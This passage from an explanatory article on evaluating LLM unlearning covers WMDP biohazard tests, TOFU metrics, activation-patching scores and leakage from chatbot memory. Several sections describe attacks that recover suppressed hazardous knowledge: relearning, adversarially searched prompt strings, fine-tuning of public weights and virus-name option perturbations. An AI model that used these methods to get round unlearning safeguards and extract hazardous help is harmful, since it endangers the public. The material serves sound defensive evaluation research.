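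The filtered models might have scored lower only because the filter had removed practice at multiple-choice tests. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model and the one with the looser filter on almost 99,000 multiple-choice examples. Both improved by about two points on the 868 questions, so the gap of about ten points remained. This is good evidence that the filtered model knows less. Before this extra training, it scored less than one point below the unfiltered model on MMLU.

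O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method related to RMU that changes a finished model's internal activations on hazardous text. Circuit breaking did slightly better on multiple-choice questions, and filtering did slightly better on the version without answer options, where the filtered models scored no better than chance. Which method came out ahead therefore depended on the question format.

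These models are small by current standards, and even the unfiltered one knew only a moderate amount about the subject. The experiment doesn't show how much a far larger model could work out from the biology left after filtering.

### When the model has to write its answer

WMDP's scoring program records one of the four answer letters as the model's answer even when the model would never write any of them. In *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied 12 unlearning methods to Llama-3 8B and tested the resulting models on WMDP's biology questions when they had to write a response.

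They sorted the methods into three families: divergence-driven methods such as NPO, representation misalignment methods such as RMU, and rejection-based methods, which are forms of refusal training.

A second language model graded the written test by judging whether each reply implied the correct answer. NPO and RMU had nearly the same multiple-choice accuracy, 28% and 27%, but their written results differed considerably. In one example, both unlearned models chose the same wrong letter. When asked to write an answer, the NPO model repeated a meaningless string and the RMU model produced an irrelevant sentence fragment.

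The model's scores for the answer letters help explain this. NPO had lowered the scores of all four letters to almost the same level, far below those of the meaningless tokens that now scored highest. RMU had kept the letters' scores at roughly their old level but changed their order. Multiple-choice accuracy counts both of these changes as forgetting.

NPO also damaged performance on harmless tasks. Models unlearned with NPO did much worse than those unlearned with RMU on tests that required writing, such as school mathematics and following instructions. Multiple-choice tests detected some of this damage too. Fan and colleagues write that the two methods scored about equally on multiple-choice tests of general ability, but their appendix gives MMLU scores of 46% for NPO and 60% for RMU.

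Refusal training, by contrast, looked weak on the multiple-choice test, which gives a model no way to refuse, but its results on the written tests varied much more. The best refusal-trained model, which learned to prefer refusals to correct answers, stayed close to the original model on the written tests of general ability. Representation misalignment had the best average across both formats, counting both forgetting and general ability, followed by refusal training and then the divergence-driven methods.

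The prompts in the written test, called "Open-QA", listed the four options and included two worked examples that showed the model how to reply with one of them. The test therefore measures whether a model can write out the right option, not whether it can produce the answer unaided. Gibberish also counts as successful forgetting. That may be acceptable for a safety claim when the questions are hazardous, but only if the model still writes normally about everything else.

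### One changed wrong answer

Thaker and colleagues tested how well unlearning separates hazardous questions from harmless ones. In each of a set of ordinary MMLU questions, they replaced one randomly chosen wrong option with the name of a well-known virus that appears often in WMDP's unlearning documents. They kept the correct answer and excluded questions containing "NOT" or "EXCEPT", for which the virus might have been a valid answer. The change should not have made the questions harder for someone who knew the subject.

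The original Zephyr model generally did slightly better on the altered questions, probably because the new option was easy to rule out. The RMU version lost nearly 30 points on college biology and about 28 overall, which left its overall score close to chance. A version of RMU with extra training meant to make it more robust did even worse, scoring below chance in every category that Thaker and colleagues report.

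The model can't have lost the knowledge needed for these questions, since it answered many of them correctly before the change. The virus's name probably disrupted its answers. This fits RMU's training, which teaches the model to scramble its activations on text that resembles the forget set. RMU's good MMLU score therefore depends partly on how rarely ordinary MMLU questions mention such terms. A nurse who mentions the virus while asking about an unrelated medicine could get a useless answer.

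The experiment shows that testing hazardous and harmless questions separately can make a method look much more selective than it is. It used one virus name and one base model, and it doesn't show that the hazardous knowledge is still there.

Even without altered options, RMU roughly halved Zephyr's accuracy on virology, while its accuracy on college biology fell only from 68.1% to 63.2%. Whether the loss in virology is a failure depends on what the developer wants the model to keep. O'Brien and colleagues used high school and college biology to test harmless knowledge, and left out virology because it overlaps too much with WMDP. A developer who wants the model to teach medical students would need it to keep some virology.

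### From knowledge to help, and from help to risk

A model can help with something it hasn't memorised. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked models each question with and without the abstract in the prompt. The models trained on filtered data did well when they had the abstract. Filtering therefore gives little protection if the user already has the document or the model can search the web. Models with circuit breaking mostly failed to use the abstract, so the two methods can complement each other.

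Whether a model's help is hazardous also depends on what the user already knows. Bogen and colleagues describe someone who has a recipe for a toxic substance and needs help understanding one step. The explanation may be innocuous, and a multiple-choice test may not cover it, but it could be all that the person lacks. A model that knows every fact on the test may also be unable to assist an attack, because O'Brien and colleagues note that this may require other abilities, such as interpreting images or using software tools.

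Testing whether a model can give usable help requires tasks. For safety, these should be harmless but need skills similar to those used in hazardous work, such as planning a routine experiment or working out why one failed. Both O'Brien and colleagues and Bogen and colleagues ask what people could find with an ordinary search engine. A study could therefore give one group only web search, a second group web search and the original model, and a third group web search and the unlearned model.

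Suppose 30% of participants complete the task without either model, 45% with the original model and 32% with the unlearned one. The original model added 15 percentage points and the unlearned one added 2. If the study was large enough, this would support the claim that unlearning removed most of the model's help. With 50 people in each group, chance alone could easily produce a 15-point difference.

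Even a good study of this kind doesn't measure risk, which also depends on how many people want to cause harm, what they already know, what materials they can get and what else might stop them. Bogen and colleagues observe that companies' safety frameworks often define risk in terms of both the model and its users. Under OpenAI's, for example, the question is whether a model would enable someone with only basic training in a relevant field to create a threat. An unlearning paper can provide evidence about the model's contribution, but the other factors require information from outside the laboratory.

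### Why a safety claim needs no retrained reference

A safety claim depends on how much hazardous help the model gives, rather than how closely it resembles a model retrained without the removed data. A model retrained without 100 virology papers might be as hazardous as before, because textbooks cover the same facts. An unlearned model that knew far less than the retrained one would be a poor result for deletion because the two wouldn't match, but it would be a good result for safety if it stayed useful for other things.

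The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues help researchers distinguish a model that lacks knowledge from one that is damaged. But a developer can make a safety claim without matching them, and matching them isn't enough if people can still get dangerous help.

A WMDP score can't support a claim of deletion, because the benchmark doesn't specify any training examples to delete. It can't support a privacy claim either, because none of its questions test for personal details. A model could score 25%, the result expected from guessing, and still give out someone's phone number.

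### Who has access to the model

Further training can restore knowledge that unlearning has only suppressed. A company that hosts its model can limit this by not offering such training or by checking customers' training data. It can also filter prompts and replies, watch for suspicious use, close accounts and withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, anyone can train the model further and run it without filters, and the company can't recall the copies.

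The same unlearning result can therefore be adequate for a hosted model and inadequate for a published one. O'Brien and colleagues report that their filtered models resisted further training on the subject far longer than models with circuit breaking did, though they acknowledge that the amount of training they tried was not very large in absolute terms. Such a test also needs a separate check to determine whether the training recovers old knowledge or teaches new facts. None of their models, including those that combined filtering and circuit breaking, resisted a tester who both trained the model further and supplied the relevant document.

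As with a privacy claim, the developer has to name the adversary. Thaker and colleagues recommend this for all unlearning papers. "The model has lost hazardous knowledge" is too vague to test, but a study could disprove a claim such as "People with basic training in biology get no more help from this hosted service than from web search."

### How to test a safety claim

The developer should begin with a written policy that lists the abilities the model should lose and the related ones it should keep. Experts in the field should write it before anyone runs the unlearning method, so that the results can't influence where the boundary falls. They should withhold some test questions and some question formats from whoever develops the method.

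Most questions should be open-ended, and experts should grade the replies. The grades should distinguish correct answers, wrong answers, refusals and gibberish, because a single failure score would combine the last three. Multiple-choice questions are still useful as a quick check if the developer removes those that can be answered using shortcuts. On 868 questions, a model that guesses will usually score between 22% and 28%, so differences within that range aren't meaningful. A score well below 22% suggests that the model can still recognise the right answers and is avoiding them.

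To test whether the model provides usable help, the developer needs to give people harmless but realistic tasks and compare those who use the model with a group that works without it. Some participants using the model should have relevant documents to give it, since real users often would.

The tests of nearby knowledge should include introductory virology or computer security if the policy protects them, as well as harmless questions that mention terms from the hazardous field. These tests, too, should require the model to write its answers. Evaluators should also run the original model on the same tests to see whether its answers were already poor before unlearning.

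All of these tests should use the access that real users will have. For a hosted model, that means the complete service with its filters, and for a model with public weights, it means the model alone, both as published and after further training.

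## How can the tests themselves be tested?

An unlearning test can make two kinds of error. It can pass a model that still knows the material, or fail one that doesn't.

*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* gives an example of a false pass. In TOFU, the invented author Hsiao Yun-Hwa typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience. When asked which language she writes in, a model treated with NPO replied that she mainly writes in English. The reply shares only three words, in order, with the training answer, so the ROUGE score fell from 1.00 before unlearning to 0.20. The probability of the training answer fell from 0.98 to 0.06. Both drops suggest forgetting, although the reply is correct. A model that had never seen the author might also guess English, and neither score shows whether this model guessed or remembered.

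A test can also wrongly fail a model. In TOFU's sanity checks, a plain pretrained Llama that had never seen any of the invented authors still failed, with a forget quality below 0.05.

Researchers can find out how often a test makes these errors by running it on models whose true state they know. This is called meta-evaluation.

### Telling models with and without the knowledge apart

Dorna and colleagues tested 12 metrics in OpenUnlearning. They used TOFU's 10 percent forget set and trained 60 models from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. Half of the models learned the facts about the forget-set authors from the original answers, paraphrased answers or Wikipedia-style biographies. The other half never learned those facts, but some of them trained on the same questions with wrong answers, or on biographies of real celebrities. A metric that reacts only to the style of the training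 data should therefore do badly.

Dorna and colleagues call a metric faithful if it gives higher scores to models that have the knowledge. They measure this with an AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen model with the knowledge scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it. Suppose three models with the knowledge score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three without it score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The model with the knowledge scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs (all but 0.4 against 0.5), so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

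With 30 models on each side, there are 900 pairs. ROUGE had an AUC of 0.79, which amounts to about 189 pairs in the wrong order. Dorna and colleagues' modified truth ratio had an AUC of 0.95, or about 45 pairs in the wrong order.

But none of those 60 models had gone through unlearning. An unlearning method may lower exactly the number a metric measures, as NPO did with the probability of the answer about Hsiao Yun-Hwa. Dorna and colleagues therefore also measured robustness on roughly 400 unlearned models.

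One of their stress tests compresses the model by storing its weights at 4-bit precision. Compression can't add knowledge, so a metric that shows more knowledge afterwards probably missed some before. If $m$ is the score before compression and $m'$ the score after it, with higher values meaning more knowledge, robustness is

$$Q = \min\left(\frac{m}{m'},\, 1\right).$$

A score that rises from 0.20 to 0.40 gives $Q = 0.5$.

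The other stress test is relearning, in which the unlearned model and a retrained reference both train on the forget set for one pass. Both will learn something, so the test compares how much their scores rise:

$$R = \min\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{ref}}}{\Delta_{\text{unl}}},\, 1\right).$$

If the reference's score rises by 0.20 and the unlearned model's by 0.40, $R$ is 0.5. The unlearned model probably still had some of the knowledge, and the metric wrongly classified it as unlearned. Dorna and colleagues excluded models that had lost over 20% of their utility and models that the metric hadn't classified as unlearned.

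| Metric | Faithfulness | Compression | Relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorization | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Probability of a paraphrased answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Min-K% membership inference | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Min-K%++ membership inference | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.61 |

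Extraction strength, which ranked first, measures how little of an answer the model must be given to complete the rest exactly. If it needs the first four tokens of a 20-token answer, the score is 0.8. Exact memorization is the share of tokens the model predicts correctly when given all the true tokens before them. The four membership inference scores separated the 60 models fairly well but changed a lot under the stress tests, so Dorna and colleagues warn against relying on them alone.

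Small differences in the table mean little, because each pool had only 30 models and many of them differed only in learning rate or length of training. An AUC of 0.95 is hardly distinguishable from one of 0.92. Dorna and colleagues also describe faithfulness and robustness as minimum requirements, so a metric that meets both may still not be a good one.

### Looking inside the model

*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) extended the comparison to 20 metrics, using 150 unlearned models from eight methods. One metric was the paper's own Unlearning Depth Score (UDS). Most of the others use a model's replies or the probabilities behind them, whereas UDS tests whether the original model can still recover the forgotten facts from the unlearned model's internal activations.

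The method uses three models: the original, the retrained reference and the unlearned one. The researchers give the original model a forget-set question with its correct answer and record the probability it assigns to the key words, such as a book title. They then replace its activations at one layer with those of the reference, which never learned the fact, and measure how far the log-probability of the key words drops. A large drop means the original model encodes the fact at that layer. They repeat the replacement with the unlearned model's activations. If the drop is just as large, the unlearned model no longer encodes the fact at that layer.

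With $\Delta^{\text{ref}}_l$ and $\Delta^{\text{unl}}_l$ as the two drops at layer $l$, the score for one question is

$$\text{UDS} = \frac{\sum_l \Delta^{\text{ref}}_l \cdot \text{clip}\left(\Delta^{\text{unl}}_l / \Delta^{\text{ref}}_l,\, 0,\, 1\right)}{\sum_l \Delta^{\text{ref}}_l},$$

where clip limits the ratio to between 0 and 1, and the sums cover only layers where the reference causes a drop of more than 0.05. Suppose the fact is in two layers. The reference causes drops of 1.0 and 0.5, and the unlearned model causes drops of 0.2 and 0.4. The ratios are 0.2 and 0.8, and their weighted average is 0.4, so less than half of the knowledge is gone. As a check, the researchers scored models that had never seen 10% or 50% of the forget set. At 1 billion parameters these got 0.15 and 0.50.

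UDS came first in the meta-evaluation, with a faithfulness of 0.971 and an overall score of 0.951. A metric that applies the original model's output layer to the unlearned model's intermediate activations came second at 0.902. Extraction strength came third at 0.875 and was again the best metric that needs only a model's outputs. The worst metric, at 0.051, compares the overall geometry of two models' activations, which even brief training changes a great deal.

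The top two metrics can give very different scores for the same fact. In one example, a model trained to prefer "I don't know" had supposedly forgotten that an author wrote historical fiction. The second-placed metric scored the fact as 80% erased, while UDS scored it as 21% erased. Unlearning had moved the information into a form that the output layer couldn't decode directly but the original model's remaining layers still could.

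Lee, Kim and Jo also changed the robustness formulas. Under Dorna and colleagues' version, a score that falls after compression gets full marks, even if it fell because compression had made the model's writing worse. The new version penalises changes in both directions:

$$Q = 1 - \frac{|m' - m|}{|m'| + |m|}.$$

A fall from 0.40 to 0.20 used to score 1 and now scores 0.67. The relearning formula changed in a similar way. The truth ratio ranked third of 12 metrics in the earlier meta-evaluation and ninth of the same 12 in this one.

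The new formulas don't explain all the differences between the two studies. Min-K%'s score on compression rose from 0.48 to 0.92, but on the same models the new formula could raise an average of 0.48 to at most 0.65. Differences between the models probably account for the rest. Dorna and colleagues tested compression only on models unlearned at the lowest learning rate, where compression does most to undo unlearning, whereas the 150 models covered three learning rates for each method. A metric's robustness score therefore applies to the models it was tested on and may not hold for others.

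UDS came first even on faithfulness, where the formula was unchanged, so the researchers' own formula doesn't fully explain why their metric won. Its lead over the truth ratio (0.947) was small, though. UDS also has practical limits, which matter more. It needs the weights of all three models, including a retrained reference. A simpler version without the reference ranks unlearned models in almost the same order, but its values have no fixed scale. Because of the clipping, UDS also doesn't distinguish correct unlearning from damage that goes further than the reference.

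A high UDS doesn't guarantee privacy either. The best model from UNDIAL, one of the eight methods, had a UDS of 0.87, above the 0.77 threshold that best separated models with and without the knowledge. But it scored only 0.09 out of 1 for resembling the reference under membership inference.

### When the test supplies the answers

Stress tests rely on the assumption that the information they recover was in the model all along. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that the test itself may have added that information.

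Feng and colleagues rewrote TOFU as 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten for each invented author. They then trained Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on 100, 200 or 500 of these questions and tested it on questions about other authors. Since the authors are unrelated, learning about some should not help with the rest, but accuracy on the unseen questions rose significantly. The researchers conclude that TOFU contains spurious correlations, meaning accidental patterns that let a model guess facts about one author from facts about others.

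Some of the improvement may come from practice at multiple-choice questions, since Phi-1.5 is a small model. Either way, a relearning test on TOFU can seem to show recovered knowledge in a model that never had any. Evaluators can correct for this by giving a retrained reference model the same training and counting only the difference, as the relearning formula does.

Some recoveries are good evidence that knowledge survived unlearning. Feng and colleagues cite an experiment by Łucki and colleagues in which RMU had lowered a model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%. Training on five examples from the retain set raised it back to 62.4%. Five harmless examples can hardly teach a model the answers to hundreds of expert questions, so most of that knowledge must have survived.

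Prompts can also carry information. Łucki and colleagues had used an automatic search to find a string of 100 tokens that, placed before each question, raised an unlearned model's accuracy on the biology questions to nearly 55%. Feng and colleagues asked whether the string could contain the answers. The model has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, so 100 tokens can hold

$$100 \times \log_2 32{,}000 \approx 1{,}500 \text{ bits}.$$

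Picking one of four options takes two bits. There are just under 1,300 questions, and giving the answers to 55% of them takes about

$$1{,}300 \times 2 \times 0.55 = 1{,}430 \text{ bits}.$$

The string is therefore long enough to hold the answers. In theory it could be much shorter, because guessing already gets a quarter of the questions right. By a standard result in information theory, about 380 bits would be enough for 55% accuracy.

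A string with room for the answers may not contain them. The search used fewer than ten questions, and it is hard to see how it could have picked up the answers to more than a thousand others. Feng and colleagues tried to settle this with a second experiment. They trained a small Llama model on the biology questions until it had memorised them, then searched for a string that worked on that model, using seven questions. Putting the string in front of the same questions raised the accuracy of the ordinary Llama, without this training, from 39.9% to 53.8%.

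They take this as evidence that prompts can inject knowledge. But the ordinary Llama had not unlearned anything, and the string may just have made it better at choosing among four letters. Trying the string on unrelated multiple-choice questions would help separate the two explanations, as would trying it on a model that had never learned the biology, such as those O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data.

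The choice of answer format can also lead a tester to overstate or understate how much a model knows. The string that produced about 54% accuracy when the test read off the most probable letter gave only 26.3% when the model had to write its answer. Relearning also usually needed fewer examples when their format matched that of the data used for unlearning.

Feng and colleagues propose two principles. *Minimal information injection* means that a test should add as little information to the model as possible, and they suggest that papers report a budget for the added information. *Downstream task awareness* means that tests should cover the ways people will use the model, including open-ended questions.

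They also recommend the adversarial compression ratio, which limits injection by design. It divides the length of a text by the length of the shortest prompt that makes the model produce it. If the shortest prompt for a 30-token sentence is 10 tokens, the ratio is 3, and most of the sentence probably came from the model. A high ratio is therefore strong evidence that the model has memorised the text, but a low one doesn't show that the information is gone.

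### Questions that belong to both sets

Nearly all unlearning benchmarks test the forget set and the retain set with separate questions. A method can therefore do well by detecting which set a question comes from, blocking the answer if it is a forget question, and otherwise leaving the model alone. The keyword filter for TOFU did this, and its success depended on each question belonging to only one set.

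Thaker and colleagues joined pairs of TOFU questions, one about an author in the forget set and one about an author in the retain set. In one pair, the forget question asks for the author born in Astana on a certain day in 1952, and the retain question asks for an author born in Accra in 1953. A retrained model made something up about the first author and named the second correctly.

The unlearned models tended to treat the whole prompt as belonging to either the forget set or the retain set. On this pair, a model trained to prefer refusals declined to answer either question. ECO, which uses a classifier to detect forget questions, classified the pair as a retain question and named both authors. Across all the pairs, both methods more often refused both questions, so they scored much lower on the retained authors than when asked about those authors alone. Gradient ascent scored about the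 same either way, but its score when asked about the retained authors alone was already lower than those of the other two methods.

BLUR, a benchmark by Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025), applies the same idea to TOFU, Who's Harry Potter, WMDP and RWKU. It measures how much of the original model's answer to a retain question remains after unlearning, both when the question appears alone and when it follows a forget question. The table shows the average overlap with the original model's answer.

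| Benchmark and method | Retain question alone | After a forget question |
|---|---|---|
| Who's Harry Potter, gradient ascent | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| Who's Harry Potter, NPO | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| WMDP, gradient ascent | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| WMDP, NPO | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| RWKU, gradient ascent | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| RWKU, NPO | 0.19 | 0.05 |

The overlap fell by half or more in every case, but unlearning may not account for the whole drop. Hu, Kale and colleagues don't report how much the original model's answers change when it gets two questions at once. In one of their examples, that model stated Euler's theorem quite differently after a biology question than when asked about the theorem alone. Pairing two retain questions would show how much of the drop comes from the format.

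BLUR also repeats an experiment by Thaker and colleagues, who put the name of a virus among the wrong options of ordinary exam questions, but it uses a list of terms from the forget set. RMU's accuracy fell from 61% to 50%, whereas gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB stayed within about two points of their earlier scores. Not all unlearning methods share this weakness, which is a good reason to test more than one.

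Some single questions belong to both the forget set and the retain set. Hu, Kale and colleagues ask whether a model that has unlearned information about biological weapons should still say if Botox is a suitable treatment for migraines, since botulinum toxin is both a medicine and a poison. Someone has to decide whether the model should answer before a classifier can sort that question correctly.

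BLUR's relearning data offers a partial check on whether retraining itself supplies the answers. It contains texts closely related to the forgotten subject but without the answers, texts on more distant subjects, and meaningless placeholder Latin. After gradient ascent on WMDP, the overlap with the original answers was 0.12. Training on the related text raised it to 0.31, the more distant text to 0.17 and the Latin to 0.15. The Latin can't have taught the model any biology, so the rise of about 0.03 probably occurred because the model had started to write normally again. The much larger rise after training on related text is better evidence of surviving knowledge, though a model that never learned the subject should get the same training for comparison.

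### Deletions that a test cannot see

A person or publisher can ask for any part of the training data to be removed, but most papers test only a few forget sets. In *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning*, Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026) ask whether anyone could verify unlearning for every possible request from what they can observe of the model.

One study tested membership inference on deletions that were known to be exact, because the models had been retrained without the deleted example. It trained 502 models on two datasets, leaving out single examples. The test had to recognise each deletion without raising too many false alarms about models that had kept the example. It missed many of the deletions, so a method that deleted data perfectly would also have failed the test for some requests. For 7.8% of the examples, the test succeeded only when it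 used more of the model's internal activations than the part the final layer uses.

Luo and colleagues then proved a limit on one family of tests. Suppose there are $n$ examples, and for each the test computes a score from the same $d$ measurements of the model, as a weighted sum. The score for an example should be at least $a$ when that example is gone, and between $-b$ and $b$ when a different one is gone. With $\rho = b/a$, the test needs

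$$d \ge \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho^2}.$$

With 256 examples, keeping false signals to at most 5% of the true one requires at least 157 measurements. If false signals can reach 25%, the minimum falls to 16. This limit applies only to tests that use weighted sums of the measurements, but the measurements can be of any kind.

Requests to delete several examples are harder to verify because the developer may have deleted only some of them. Suppose a publisher asks for the removal of books 1 and 2. A test needs to give a high score if both are gone, and a low score if the developer removed books 1 and 3, or 2 and 3. But if the measurements for the complete deletion lie exactly halfway between those for the two partial ones, any weighted sum of the measurements gives the complete deletion the average of the other two scores, so it can't score high when they both score low.

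A test can look reliable just because nobody tried it on an incomplete deletion, so researchers should include such cases when they validate it. Luo and colleagues looked for the best possible score for each of the 120 pairs in a set of 16 records, allowing false signals of up to 25%. All 120 pairs passed when they compared the deletion of a pair only with deletions of entirely different records. No pair passed when they also included cases where one of the two requested records remained.

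The clearest experiment is a toy problem in which a model learns to generate coloured shapes. The training data contains each of the 256 combinations of 16 colours and 16 shapes once. Deleting the red circle should stop the model from generating red circles and leave the other 255 combinations equally likely. A test covers a combination if it detects that combination's deletion at least 90% of the time and gives a false positive at most 5% of the time when any other combination is deleted instead.

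Luo and colleagues retrained a model for each of 256 deletions, drew 1,020 samples from each model and gave the same samples to several tests. Tests that counted combinations of colour and shape detected every deletion, while tests that counted colours and shapes separately detected none. Each remaining combination should appear about four times in 1,020 samples, so one that never appears is almost certainly gone. But deleting a red combination lowers the number of red shapes only from about 64 to 60, which could easily happen by chance.

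Luo and colleagues used the better test to compare unlearning methods. Gradient ascent and NPO, without training on retained data, passed every check for the requested combination but covered none of the deletions, because they had also disturbed the other combinations. In the main comparison, the best approximate method covered 98% of deletions with 16 combinations, 29% with 64 and 17% with 256. More training helped, and five of 28 configurations covered all 256 after 800 steps. The results show that even in a very simple case, success on a few chosen requests is weak evidence of success on the rest. The models are tiny, so the results don't predict how the methods would perform on a language model.

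### A test proved on one goal may fail on another

Both large meta-evaluations of metrics used TOFU's invented authors and a model with 1 billion parameters. Dorna and colleagues say their findings need extending to other unlearning setups, and Lee, Kim and Jo say UDS needs extending to other benchmarks. A meta-evaluation also depends on someone labelling each model as one that should pass or fail, and the right label depends on the goal of unlearning.

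A model that retains all its information about an author but reliably refuses to discuss her should pass a test of output suppression and fail a test of data deletion. A metric that classifies this model correctly for one goal therefore misclassifies it for the other.

Dorna and colleagues label models by what they know, so their positive pool includes models that trained on paraphrases or biographies and never saw the original answers. These labels suit a test of whether a model knows the facts, but someone testing whether a particular document was in the training data might label the same models negative. The AUC of 0.93 for Min-K% therefore shows that it can detect knowledge of TOFU's authors, but not necessarily that it can identify the exact records a model trained on.

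| Goal | A model the test should fail | A model the test should pass |
|---|---|---|
| Data deletion | One that trained on the forget set and now refuses to answer | The retrained reference, even if it knows the facts from other documents |
| Keeping personal details from a named adversary | One that gives this adversary the details | One that gives this adversary nothing beyond a guess |
| Output suppression of a protected text | One that prints the text | One that never prints it, even if its weights still encode it |
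| Capability reduction | One that helps with the hazardous task, whatever it learned from | One that never learned the subject |

Some metrics will probably transfer better than others. Extraction strength measures how easily a model completes a text exactly, which is close to a publisher's concern. But a test for copying would have to be tried on models that had seen a book only in quotations and reviews, and TOFU has no equivalent of those. Extraction strength is much less suitable for hazardous knowledge, because a model can explain a procedure in its own words.

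O'Brien and colleagues' filtered and unfiltered models could be the start of a pool for hazardous biology. But there are only a few of them, and each had to be trained from scratch, whereas Dorna and colleagues made their 60 models with short fine-tuning runs.

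## What must a paper state and test for its result to support its claim?

If a paper's abstract states that a new method "unlearns private, copyrighted and hazardous content", nobody can check the claim, because it covers several goals that need different tests. To fix this, some researchers would restrict the use of the word "unlearn", while others would only ask authors to define it.

### The dispute over the word

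Yoon and colleagues would reserve "machine unlearning" for data deletion and call the other goals suppression, editing, refusal or alignment. Their best argument is that the term originally meant producing a model that matches one retrained without the data, so a regulator who reads it in a company's report may assume that the company has done that. They also point to papers that give data deletion as their motive but measure success with an output-failure metric.

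There is also a good case for using "unlearning" broadly. In ordinary English, the word covers any method of making a model forget something. Many people who ask for removal care only about what the model reveals, and developers can often stop it from revealing something without access to the training data. New terms also wouldn't change the titles of existing papers. One proposal is therefore to add qualifiers, such as "data unlearning" and "behavior unlearning". Yoon and colleagues call this a reasonable compromise, as long as each qualifier also determines what counts as evidence.

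Ren and colleagues keep the broad term and sort methods by whether their designers intend removal or suppression. This helps a developer choose a method, since a data protection law may demand removal while a chatbot may only need to stop giving certain answers. But a designer's intention doesn't establish what a method does. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment with three groups of TOFU-style questions: ones to forget, ones to retain, and ones the model had never seen. The model's internal representations of all three were similar at first. After gradient ascent, a method intended for removal, the forget questions formed a separate cluster, far from the other two groups. A model that had lost the data should represent those questions like the unseen ones, so this model had apparently learned to recognise them instead.

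*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) proposes separate terms for two problems. Roughly, untraining undoes the effect of training on particular examples, and unlearning removes what those examples stand for. This is nearly the reverse of the usage of Yoon and colleagues, for whom "unlearning" is the narrow term. The paper asks authors to state which problem they address, and reviewers to consider this when requesting more baselines or metrics.

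The two sides therefore disagree much more about names than about evidence. Qualifiers are probably easier to adopt, but a paper on "data unlearning" that reports only refusals would mislead readers just as much as a paper on "unlearning" that did the same.

### Stating the claim before testing it

Whichever of the goals a paper has, its authors need to settle five things before they see the results. Suppose that a company's health assistant may now reveal the diagnosis that the woman included in her forum post.

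| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Target | Her name together with her diagnosis, in any wording. General information about the disease must stay. |
| Part of the system covered | The model, the documents it can search, its saved memory of conversations, and stored replies |
| Adversary | A customer who can send 100 messages in any of five languages |
| Reference | How often the same customer would name the right disease using an assistant that never had her data |
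| Thresholds | At most 1% more correct answers than the reference, and at most one point lost on general medical questions |

A paper must set its threshold before running the test, because someone who picks one afterwards can make almost any result pass. For example, if 4% of attempts get the model to reveal a diagnosis it was supposed to unlearn, a limit of 5% will look sensible.

In their September 2026 survey, Xu and colleagues offer a five-layer framework for finding gaps between what a paper states and what it tests. The layers are what someone asked to remove and keep, which components the request covers, where in those components the information sits, what the method changes there, and what the tests support.

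One example is ToolDelete, a method for making a model lose the ability to use certain tools. The request is to remove those abilities and keep the others. The system is a single model with the abilities stored in its weights, and the method retrains those weights towards answers that don't use the tools. In one test on a 7-billion-parameter model, removing a fifth of the tools lowered performance on tasks that needed them from 75.7 to 28.7, while performance with the remaining tools stayed at about 73. This supports the claim that the model became worse at using the deleted tools, but not that information from earlier tool calls is gone, because files and messages that the tools created are outside the model.

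### When a claim passes

Xu and colleagues also give a rule for deciding whether a removal claim has passed. It requires

$$V_{p,a,h} \le \epsilon_p, \qquad Q_h \ge \eta, \qquad D_h \le \kappa.$$

Here $V_{p,a,h}$ measures how much of the target someone can still get by path $p$, with access $a$, at time $h$ after the unlearning. $Q_h$ measures how useful the system remains, and $D_h$ measures how much the unlearning changed things it should have left alone. The limits $\epsilon_p$, $\eta$ and $\kappa$ come from the policy the developer declared beforehand.

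The conditions must hold for every combination of listed path, kind of access and time, so a good average can't make up for one bad result. Four paths, two kinds of access and three times give 24 leakage results. If 23 are 0% and one is 30%, the claim fails even though the average is only 1.25%.

The developer must also inspect the system to confirm that the source records and their copies are gone. A failed inspection rules out a pass. A missing test or inspection leaves the claim unsupported but doesn't disprove it. For example, if nobody tested the health assistant in Spanish, the company can't report success for a request that covers Spanish, but nobody has shown that the assistant leaks in Spanish either.

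The boundary also has to stay fixed. If the assistant's saved memory still reveals the diagnosis, the company can't exclude that memory from the request and claim success. It can report that the model alone passed, but it hasn't met the woman's request.

Xu and colleagues suggest reporting the percentage of paths with completed tests and the percentage that passed. Suppose the company tests the model, the document search and the memory, but not the stored replies. With equal weights, it has tested three of four paths, or 75%. If it counts the model's answers in three languages as three paths, it has tested five of six, or 83%, without doing any more work. Comparing two systems therefore requires the same list of paths for both.

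The rule covers only the paths that someone thought to list, and meeting it doesn't show that the thresholds are sensible. A limit for each request can also hide cumulative damage. Ren and colleagues calculate that if each of 20 successive requests reduces a model's usefulness by 3%, the total loss could reach about 45%. A company that handles many requests therefore also needs a limit on the total loss.

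### Where the system ends

Many chatbots search documents, remember earlier conversations and use tools. The documents, saved conversations and tools can all hold information that changing the model's weights doesn't remove. If the woman mentions her diagnosis to the assistant, the system may save the conversation, write a summary of it and later store a reply based on the summary. Deleting the conversation leaves the summary and the reply. Xu and colleagues call this split forgetting, meaning that one part of a system has lost the information while another can still reveal it.

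In one audit, researchers planted invented secrets in 50 conversation histories and then tried to extract them. After they deleted only the original messages, the worst-affected part of the memory still had a leakage score of 0.20 with one model and 0.22 with another. Rewriting the summaries roughly halved the scores. Leakage reached zero only when the researchers removed or blanked out everything derived from the messages. Until then, they could have correctly claimed that the messages were gone, but not that the memory no longer revealed the secrets.

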